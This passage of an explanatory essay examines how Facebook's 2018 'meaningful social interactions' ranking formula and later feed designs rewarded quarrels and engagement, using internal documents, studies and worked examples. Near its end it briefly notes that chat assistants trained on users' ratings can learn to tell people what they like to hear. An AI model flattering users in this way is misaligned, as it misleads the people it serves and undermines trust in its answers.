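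Most contact between friends also happens outside social media, where a social network cannot record it. In Hall's *When is social media use social interaction?*, 96.5% of the 2,388 recorded interactions that 197 people had with friends took place outside social media. In a separate study of 116 people, those who chatted or commented during five or ten minutes on social media were more likely to say that they had had a social interaction and to feel connected to others, but chatting and commenting were infrequent. Comments can therefore be a sign of real contact, but a feed that produces more of them might either add to people's contact with friends or replace other contact, such as a phone call.

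### The case for the close-friends theory

Defenders of the theory can reply that most later tests were too crude to refute it. A measure of active use may combine a message to a sister, a quarrel with a stranger and a holiday photo posted to 300 people. If only the message helps, the average will hide the benefit.

A measure that combines all active use could hide a benefit from contact with close friends. If that contact accounts for a share s of the variation in people's active use and has a correlation r with well-being, and the rest of their active use is unrelated to that contact or to well-being, the correlation between all active use and well-being is r√s. With invented values of 0.30 for r and 0.10 for s, it is 0.095, just under the 0.10 threshold below which Godard and Holtzman considered effects negligible. If quarrels, which also count as active use, do harm, the overall correlation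 could be zero or negative even though close contact helps.

Some evidence supports a benefit of this kind. Burke and Kraut (2014), in *Growing Closer on Facebook*, surveyed 3,649 users about 26,134 of their friends and found that communicating on the site was associated with changes in how close people felt, even after accounting for contact in person, by phone or by email. The correlation of 0.34 between active use and online support is also consistent with a benefit, as are the results of Godard's week of surveys.

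Support for the other half of the theory, that passive use does harm, is more mixed. *Effects of Social Media Use on Youth and Adolescent Mental Health* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Greenshaw, 2025) examined 43 earlier reviews and concluded that passive use and problematic use had the strongest links to harm. But the definitions vary here too. One definition in the paper counts night-time use as passive and links active use with cyberbullying and sexting. Much of the harm from passive use, defined this way, could come from lost sleep, which has little to do with whether someone is reading or writing.

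Crude measurement is unlikely to be hiding a large effect of contact with close friends, because the gains were still only 1–3% when Burke and Kraut separated close friends from acquaintances. The close-friends theory is plausible but unproven. Testing it requires isolating the effect of more comments from close friends over weeks or months. The Michigan experiment lasted only ten minutes, and the Canadian trial combined contact with friends with other advice, so neither did this.

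The broad theory has held up less well. It is false as a rule for everyone, because some people feel better after scrolling, and writing to a wide audience doesn't reliably help. It is also mostly too coarse to be useful as a claim about averages, since we can tell very little about how people are doing from whether they were active or passive. Much of this evidence was published after January 2018, but Facebook had noted the limits of broadcasting in its own statement, and Shakya and Christakis had already published their result on status updates.

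Even if it had been proven that comments from close friends do people good, Facebook would not have known from this how to rank posts. Burke and Kraut studied comments that friends wrote for their own reasons, and Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that comments people wrote because the feed rewarded them would do as much good.

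## Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions

In November 2017 the team behind Facebook's News Feed made meaningful interactions its goal and set out to have a score ready by the end of the year. That gave it a little over a month to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like, and a friend's reply relative to a stranger's. Most of what outsiders know about its choices comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to American authorities in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal) and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN) describe many of them.

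### How the team set the points

The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of the countries where Facebook is largest about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. According to Metz, people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the kind of interaction. Many didn't much value having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the resharer and the resharer's friends.

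The team also ran experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving a given amount of feedback. This calibrates "meaning" by how much people post. If Juan posts twice as often once his friends start commenting on his photos, counting his posts doesn't show whether the comments brought him closer to his friends or just got him into the habit of checking for comments.

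The surveys and experiments concerned people who give or receive feedback. They did not measure what other people gain from reading the exchange, although the feed's purpose is to select what people read. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

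The scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 or 30 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz reports that an RSVP earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. They may have seen different versions of the scale. A comment counted as "significant" if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

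A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested three strengths of the scale on some users before launch. She said the change was not a "sea change" because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies social media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought such a change needed thousands of different tests. He also doubted that one scale could suit every country. He said people in Myanmar, for example, saw Facebook more as a news service than as a network of friends.

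### What the points favoured

Two invented posts show how the scale works. A friend's holiday photo gets 60 likes and 5 long comments. A quarrel among strangers gets 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 30 long comments. The calculation assumes that interactions between friends count in full.

| | Friend's photo | Strangers' quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 60 × 1 = 60 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
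| Long comments | 5 × 30 = 150 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Total | 210 | 1,120 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | 210 | 336 |

The quarrel ranks above the photo even though the multiplier removes 70% of its points. If angry reactions count for nothing, it still scores 920 × 0.3 = 276, because nearly all of its remaining points come from comments. To rank it below the photo, Facebook would have had to cut the multiplier for strangers below about 0.23 or find a way to tell hostile comments from friendly ones.

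These points measure past interactions, while the feed ranked posts by predicted ones. A simplified version of the ranking formula would multiply the points for each interaction by its predicted probability and add the results. Suppose Juan has a 40% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 1% chance of writing a long comment on it. The photo scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. He has a 5% chance of liking a post in his neighbourhood group that proposes banning dogs from the park, and a 6% chance of writing a long comment on it. That post scores 0.05 + 1.8 = 1.85, which the group multiplier halves to about 0.93. It therefore ranks above the photo, although Juan is eight times as likely to like the photo and will probably comment on neither.

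The formula also included what staff called "downstream MSI". Hagey and Horwitz explain that a post was more likely to appear in someone's feed if the system expected people to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Juan reshares the post about the proposed dog ban, and his friends would write ten long comments if he did. Those expected comments add 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points to a post that had less than one. Juan would then see the post mainly because of how other people might react if he reshared it.

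### More interaction between users

By the company's own measures of activity, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal note from November 2019, described by Metz, the change brought more likes and comments between users, more daily users and more revenue during 2018. The two accounts differ on whether people spent less time on Facebook. According to another memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful, which offers some support for the emphasis on friends.

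The results varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that its reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with "appropriate amounts of video". Zuckerberg had justified the adoption of MSI partly because, he said, passively watching video was harmful, so in these countries the company was adding back some of what it had set out to reduce. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer helped increase the number of sessions.

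These figures show that people interacted more, at least for a time, but they can't show whether the interactions were meaningful, because the company counted the same actions that its formula promoted.

### Publishers and angry comments

Facebook had warned publishers that they would lose traffic. According to figures Hagey and Horwitz cite from the data firm Comscore, traffic fell from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018 by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local forum site Topix.

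In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was now going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with one another about race. If every comment was long enough to earn 30 points, the comments alone scored the same as 480,000 likes, before any multiplier. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care did much worse. Peretti also complained about junk science and gross images, and said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

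BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest in changing the formula, but Facebook's own staff examined its complaint. A research memo from November 2018 reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the posts were more negative. The researcher looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains, found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed, and warned that some publishers would profit at the expense of their readers' well-being.

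The memo is good evidence that hostility and clicks were correlated, but weaker evidence that the 2018 formula caused the correlation, because Metz's account of the memo includes no comparison with 2017. People may also have clicked more on divisive articles for the same reason they argued about them, without the comments or the ranking having any effect.

*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) reports that, across six countries, negative news posts on Facebook attracted fewer reactions and comments than other news posts, especially when they were about politics, and that negativity had no effect on sharing. The size and even the direction of the effect differed between outlets. The finding counts against the claim that Facebook's users generally reward negative news. It conflicts less with the evidence above than it may seem to, because a post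 and its comments can differ in tone. For example, people can start fighting in the comments on a cheerful list about race, and may not comment at all on a grim report about a famine.

### Political parties in Europe and the United States

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on what European politicians had told the company. Several parties claimed that the 2018 change had made politics worse, because engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had collapsed. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the formula. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

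Stars and Stripes (2021) ran a Washington Post investigation that compared some of the Polish claims with public data. Dominik Batorski, whose firm Sotrender analyses social media, found that negative posts by the major parties were more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before then. This fits the complaint about incentives, but the parties' behaviour fits it less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn negative in 2015, when it lost power and before the MSI formula existed. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, so it could have missed attacks that supporters posted elsewhere.

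The Spanish record has a similar problem. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, counted a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society. The rise covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, when Spaniards had many reasons to be angry that were unrelated to the feed.

Outside researchers have found several changes in the United States that coincide with changes to the feed:

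- Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that the total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022) puts the Republican total at 1,684,586 shares.
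- Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, followed engagement with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. They identified two shifts in which the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives engaged with widened and the quality of the news fell. They link the shifts to two major feed updates. Engagement rose in one and fell in the other.
- Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They concluded that the 2018 update sharply raised the political share of these posts by making non-political posts less visible, not by adding political ones.

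The timing weakens the evidence in each case. The Republican increase came in the autumn of 2018, months after the announcement. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that no such increase occurred on Twitter, which makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation. But Reuning cautioned that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Zaman and colleagues measured the posts published by pages and groups that users followed, not the posts the feed displayed, so their result may partly reflect publishers' decisions.

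### Corrections to the formula

Facebook changed the formula many times. The changes with the best documentation concern emoji reactions and reshares.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Every emoji reaction falls from 5 points to 4 |
| April 2019 | Facebook introduces a way to lower posts with disproportionately many angry reactions |
| Spring 2020 | Downstream MSI counts for less on civic and health posts |
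| 2020 | Every emoji reaction falls to 1.5 points |
| Autumn 2020 | "Angry" falls to zero, "love" and "sad" rise to 2, and one-character comments stop counting |
| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts |

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like". A staff member had warned that this might favour controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

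Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's article gave readers the false impression that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. The Post's figures support part of the objection. In 2020, users gave 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry reactions a week. At five points each, the angry reactions would have been worth about 2.1 billion points and the "love" reactions 55 billion. Angry reactions contributed little to the total, but they were concentrated on the posts that did the most harm.

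After Facebook cut anger's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is better evidence of cause than the parties' complaints because it describes what happened when Facebook changed the formula. But it covers only one weight, and Facebook changed several others at about the same time.

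Internal researchers had found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In early tests, reducing downstream MSI on civic and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Zuckerberg resisted extending it widely to other subjects. The rule for civic posts depended on software recognising them, and *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook note, explains that the company's classifier missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. Staff therefore planned a month-long test in those countries of dropping downstream MSI for every kind of post. They compared this with two other measures, slowing down posts that were spreading quickly and ranking posts lower if they had passed through two or more reshares.

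High scores could also keep harmful posts prominent despite the company's attempts to suppress them. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score, which would leave a post with a billion points at 500 million, still enough to stay at the top of the feed.

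### Facebook's defence and the limits of the evidence

In a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook argued that research on well-being had driven the change and that the company had kept refining the formula. It conceded that people had become more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but denied that a ranking change could explain the divisions in society. It pointed out that polarization began rising in the United States decades before social media, and had fallen in some countries where many people use social media.

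These are good reasons to doubt that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but they don't refute the narrower charge by the company's own data scientists that the formula had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. A feed can give parties a reason to attack one another even if it isn't the main source of a country's divisions.

A spokesperson also argued, in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative. Even if that is true, it defends only part of the formula, which also gave points for strangers' arguments under a party's post. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering responsible for ranking, came closer to addressing the complaint when he told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

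The evidence against the formula has serious gaps. Haugen's documents are only a selection of Facebook's internal records, and journalists received redacted copies. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published parts two, four and five of an internal series on the MSI metric in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but withheld parts one and three as sensitive. The 80% figure from Poland is a party's own estimate, and a party that campaigns negatively has an interest in blaming Facebook.

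No public experiment isolates the effect of the 2018 change on political content. The closest is the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the ranked feed contained less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed, but also less from moderate sources and more from sources that shared the user's politics. Facebook had already revised the MSI formula before the experiment. Fraxanet and colleagues add that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to the feed around the election, during the study, which may have affected the results. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about ranking in late 2020, but little about what people would have seen in 2018 without MSI.

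### The errors in the model

The formula would have promoted quarrels even if Facebook was right about the benefits of talking to close friends.

Facebook's clearest error was to count comments as signs of meaning without checking whether people were being kind. Emoji were also a poor indicator. A staff member noted in 2019 that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, although it earned the same points as "love". Even being "friends" on Facebook was an uncertain sign of closeness. In a May 2018 presentation described by Cameron and colleagues, an employee argued that ranking had made it less reliable. The employee's reasoning was that a ranked feed hides posts from people we have little in common with, so adding them as friends has almost no downside, and we add people we hardly know. Some of the employee's colleagues disagreed.

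Some weights were also wrong. The surveys had found that many people cared little about reshares of their posts, yet a reshare earned between 5 and 30 points. According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook set very high weights on features it wanted people to adopt. Live video at one point counted up to 600 times, and the company capped this at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. A weight that a company sets to promote a product does not estimate what is good for the user, even if other weights in the same formula do.

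The formula left out effects on political debate and on people who read an argument without joining it. It also changed the behaviour it was measuring. Some users posted comments that said only "yes" or "." to push posts up the feed, and until late 2020 each comment counted as much as 15 likes. If the Polish and Spanish parties described their conduct accurately, they adapted to the formula too. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, since the parties wanted votes and used the score to reach voters.

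### The feed in 2026

Facebook has since moved away from the aim it announced in 2018. Meta now says the feed aims to show posts that people find valuable, whether from people they know or accounts they have never followed. The system ranks posts from friends, groups and Pages, then adds recommended posts from strangers. News has become less prominent (*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, 2025).

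Meta still uses parts of the old formula. One of the predictions it relies on most is how many additional comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, which resembles downstream MSI. Another is how likely the user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post. Meta's definition includes comments, likes, reactions and shares, but also time spent viewing the post, so what Facebook in 2018 called passive use can now count as meaningful interaction. Meta now ranks a post lower if it predicts an angry reaction, which used to raise the post. It also uses survey answers to predict whether people will find a post worth their time, but puts this prediction in the second of three groups, below the ones it relies on most.

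## Time well spent, satisfaction surveys and regret

At the end of January 2018, Facebook reported that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, a fall of roughly 5%. It attributed the fall to changes it had made in the last quarter of 2017, before the MSI points took effect, such as showing fewer viral videos. The lost time was a sacrifice for Facebook, at least in the short run. But the figure does not show that people spent their remaining time on the site better, or that they did anything worthwhile with the time they got back.

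If 50 million hours were 5% of the total, people had been spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook. Everyone may have used the site a little less, or some people may have used it much less and others the same amount. Someone who saw fewer viral videos may have gone to bed earlier, or watched the same videos on another site. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) cites experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy than before, and some seemed happier. That suggests people can lose some of this time without harm, but it doesn't show which hours they can lose.

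### A user with two selves

People often do more of something than they think they should. Stray and colleagues noted in *What are you optimizing for?* that many people say they watch more television than they endorse in retrospect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modelled this conflict mathematically, using a platform that aims only to make its users happy but infers what they want from what they do. They compare the platform to a party host who keeps refilling the crisps because the guests keep eating them.

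Ana's evening with the comedy clips fits the model well. She has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model treats the reflective self's preferences as what she really wants. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a clip to her reflective self, for as long as she still wants to watch.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead, such as sleeping.
- q is the chance, after each clip, that her reflective self wants another.
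- p is the chance that a clip hooks her impulsive self, in which case she watches the next one without deciding to.

Her session has two parts. She first watches the clips she wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she keeps watching until a clip fails to hook her. That adds p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each costs her W. In total:

Clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

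Value to Ana = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Ana knows her own weakness, so she does not open the app if she expects the value to be negative. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the company gradually makes its clips harder to stop watching.

| Chance that a clip hooks her (p) | Clips she wanted | Clips she did not want | Total watched | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
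| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that looked only at the length of her sessions would think it was serving her better and better, until she suddenly quit. It also could not tell this case from a real improvement. If it had instead raised q to 8/9 with p at zero, by making clips that held her considered interest for longer, she would again watch nine clips, but they would be worth 18 to her instead of 6.

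A fall in use like Facebook's is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose Ana used to watch nine clips and now watches six. If the clips have become less compulsive (p falls from 0.8 to 0.5), the value of her evening rises from 6 to 9. If they have become less interesting (q falls from 0.8 to 0.5), she watches two clips she wants and four she doesn't, and the value falls to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues reject minimising the time people regret as a goal for the company, since a user who never opens the app regrets nothing. Compulsive content can also be better. If v were 3 + p in Ana's case, so that catchier clips were also funnier, her evening would be worth most to her when p was about 0.55. She would then watch 1.2 clips she did not want, but the evening would be worth 11.5, compared with 10 if no clip ever hooked her.

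Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement leaves users almost as well off as they could be. To check whether these conditions hold, a company could track how many people visit as well as how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the content has probably become more compulsive and less valuable. The company could also ask people how satisfied they were with their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, that would suggest the content is good but hard to stop watching.

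The model leaves out habit by assuming that past use does not change what Ana wants later. It also assumes which of Ana's judgments to trust when they conflict. It gives the later clips no value, but a hedonist might count some of the pleasure she takes in them.

### From clicks to survey answers

YouTube has changed its objective in roughly the direction this argument recommends. In 2012 it switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's own report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Watch time discourages clickbait, but it counts the time Ana spent on clips she did not want the same as the time she spent on clips she did. YouTube later began asking some viewers what they thought of a video, and ranked videos by predicted answers as well as engagement.

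Ranking by survey answers takes four steps:

1. The platform puts a question about an item to a small random sample of users. Random sampling matters because a few heavy users account for most likes and comments.
2. It trains a model on the answers, using what it knows about the item, the user and their past behaviour.
3. The model predicts how each user would answer for each item they might see, including the great majority who were never asked.
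4. The ranking formula multiplies the prediction by a weight and adds it to the score.

In the earlier example, Saanvi's running video scored 0.21 for Juan and the Milky Way article 0.15. Suppose Facebook predicts a 50% chance that he would call the video worth his time and a 70% chance that he would say the same of the article. With a weight of 0.5 on this prediction, the video scores 0.46 and the article 0.50, so the article now ranks first.

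Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they already used surveys in this way. Facebook has asked people whether a post was "worth your time" and, in 2020, whether a kind of post was "good for the world". The first question comes closer to Ana's problem than YouTube's does. She could give every clip five stars and still have watched three hours too many, because her ratings don't account for the sleep she lost. If asked whether a clip was worth her time, she might at least consider the lost sleep, although she may not feel its effects until morning.

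The second question addresses a different omission, a post's effect on people other than the reader. In 2020 Facebook found that the most widely seen posts were less likely than average to be rated good for the world and more likely to be rated bad for it. The first question also seems to have had wider benefits. When Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts for 15 days that year, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

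### Weaknesses of the surveys

Predicted survey answers are poor guides to real ones. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between the two, which means its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Several platforms also said that the same model could work better for some users or subjects than for others, for example better for posts about cats than for posts about politics. A company may therefore have to collect more answers about the posts that worry it most.

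Survey answers also bunch at the top of the scale. Participants in the workshop said it was hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 out of 5. They also said that "worth your time" was a low bar, so it did little to separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

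Small changes in a survey question's wording can also change the results. People give different answers about whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make others angry, and about whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. A company that ranks posts by survey answers therefore has to use its own judgment to choose among questions that would put different posts at the top.

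Some companies have chosen survey questions partly for the answers they expected. Several platforms told the workshop that they had tried different wordings until the answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees claimed that the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. An internal document described the question as support for models that would demote unwanted posts.

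It is reasonable for a company to compare users' survey answers with its classifiers, because if users independently dislike the posts the classifiers flag, that is some evidence that the classifiers work. But if the company has discarded every question on which users disagreed with the classifiers, the remaining agreement is no longer an independent check. It may only make the company's earlier decision look as if it came from users.

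### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023 to find out how far a feed can depart from what people say they want. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The second set let them separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

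Participants then saw the tweets from both sets in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also rated its leaning, said whether it attacked a political side, and reported how it made them feel about each side. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), a preprint of the same study, gives the differences between the two sets.

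| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
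| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, it was a worse guide than showing the newest. The emotional results were also mixed, since readers felt happier but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A hedonist would have to weigh these feelings against each other before calling the ranking good or bad for readers.

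Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets shown to a person as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then took the ten highest. These ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement ranking, and they made readers happier.

However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The remaining political tweets were therefore more one-sided. The simulated feed also did not differ significantly from the engagement ranking in how it made readers feel about either side.

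Milli and colleagues concluded that ranking by stated preference might reinforce people's existing beliefs, but they did not show that it does. They had not planned this part of the analysis in advance and had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. People might welcome civil posts from the other political side if the pool contained any. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the simulated feed was much less hostile, without the extra one-sidedness. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

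The result shows why asking people what they want does not settle what is good for them. A desire theorist might accept the one-sided feed because people asked for it, but someone whose list of goods includes understanding one's opponents would reject it.

### Unregretted user-seconds

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has said that the company aims to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". This is better than watch time because it leaves out time people regret. But taken literally, it also leaves out the harm that regretted time does. In each of the first four rows of the table of Ana's evenings, she watches five clips she does not regret, yet the value of her evening falls from 10 to 1. To account for this, X would have to subtract the harm done by the regretted seconds.

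To check the claim, outsiders would need X's own survey answers, if it collects any, or would have to survey users themselves and match the answers to time spent. X's published code is not enough, because code cannot show how many seconds people regret.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed, then measured which of those posts the feed promoted. Participants' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in these posts, but −0.15 with the values the feed promoted. The mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication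 found a slight match for Republicans. Participants also thought the feed fitted their values better than it did.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they objected to. Code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible but rests on only 961 actions by 149 participants. The study also did not measure regret, and someone may be glad to have argued with a post that offended them.

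### Changing the feed from outside

The largest recent field experiment changed people's real feeds without the platforms' help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited American users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and 9,386 of them kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension either left each person's feed unchanged or applied one of five new rankings, assigned at random.

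Two of the rankings reordered existing posts to favour constructive ones, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value, and a fourth replaced them with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from 95 outlets of varied political leanings. The aim was to reduce hostility between the parties, so the rankings reflected a view of what is good for society more than of what is good for each user.

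When the researchers combined the results of all five rankings, as they had planned, affective polarization (the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one) fell by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They estimate that this would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. The evidence for the effect is not strong. It passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the researchers had registered ten main outcomes. If none of ten independent outcomes had really changed, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing that threshold by luck. The effect is more credible because the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction and an earlier experiment had a similar result. As Stray and colleagues recount, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) made hostile political posts less prominent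 on X for ten days and reduced the gap by 2.1 points.

Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The rise casts doubt on the common assumption that a platform's ranking already maximizes the time people spend there. If an outside team can increase time on X while trying to do something else, X could probably change its feed in some ways without harming its own interests.

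Users reported a slightly worse experience. Every few months the researchers asked whether, on each platform, people had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 SD. The decline came mainly from adding news (0.068 SD) and adding posts that contradicted stereotypes (0.064 SD). Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the news may have been depressing, the surprising posts may have been unpleasant, or people may have valued the posts that disappeared. Adding news was also one of the two ranking changes that clearly reduced polarization, so it seems to have helped relations between the parties while making the feed slightly worse to use.

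The experiment probably understates what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what politicians and publishers post. Politicians and publishers adapt when a platform changes everyone's feed, as some did to MSI. Their adaptation could strengthen the benefits or, if they learned to imitate constructive posts, weaken them. Experiments that change only the order of posts may have even smaller effects. Stray and colleagues report that Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found no change in affective polarization when they switched people on X between the ranked and chronological feeds.

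The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on general well-being, which it measured with a standard set of five questions, such as whether people had felt cheerful and woken up rested. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and also found no difference in well-being between those with MSI ranking and a group that had kept the old feed for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Only 3,739 people completed the Challenge's final survey, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

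## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write the answers that users rate, whereas a feed only selects from posts that other people have written. Training an assistant on those ratings therefore shapes what it writes, and a developer that misinterprets the ratings can end up with an assistant that tells people what they like to hear.

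### From ratings to behaviour

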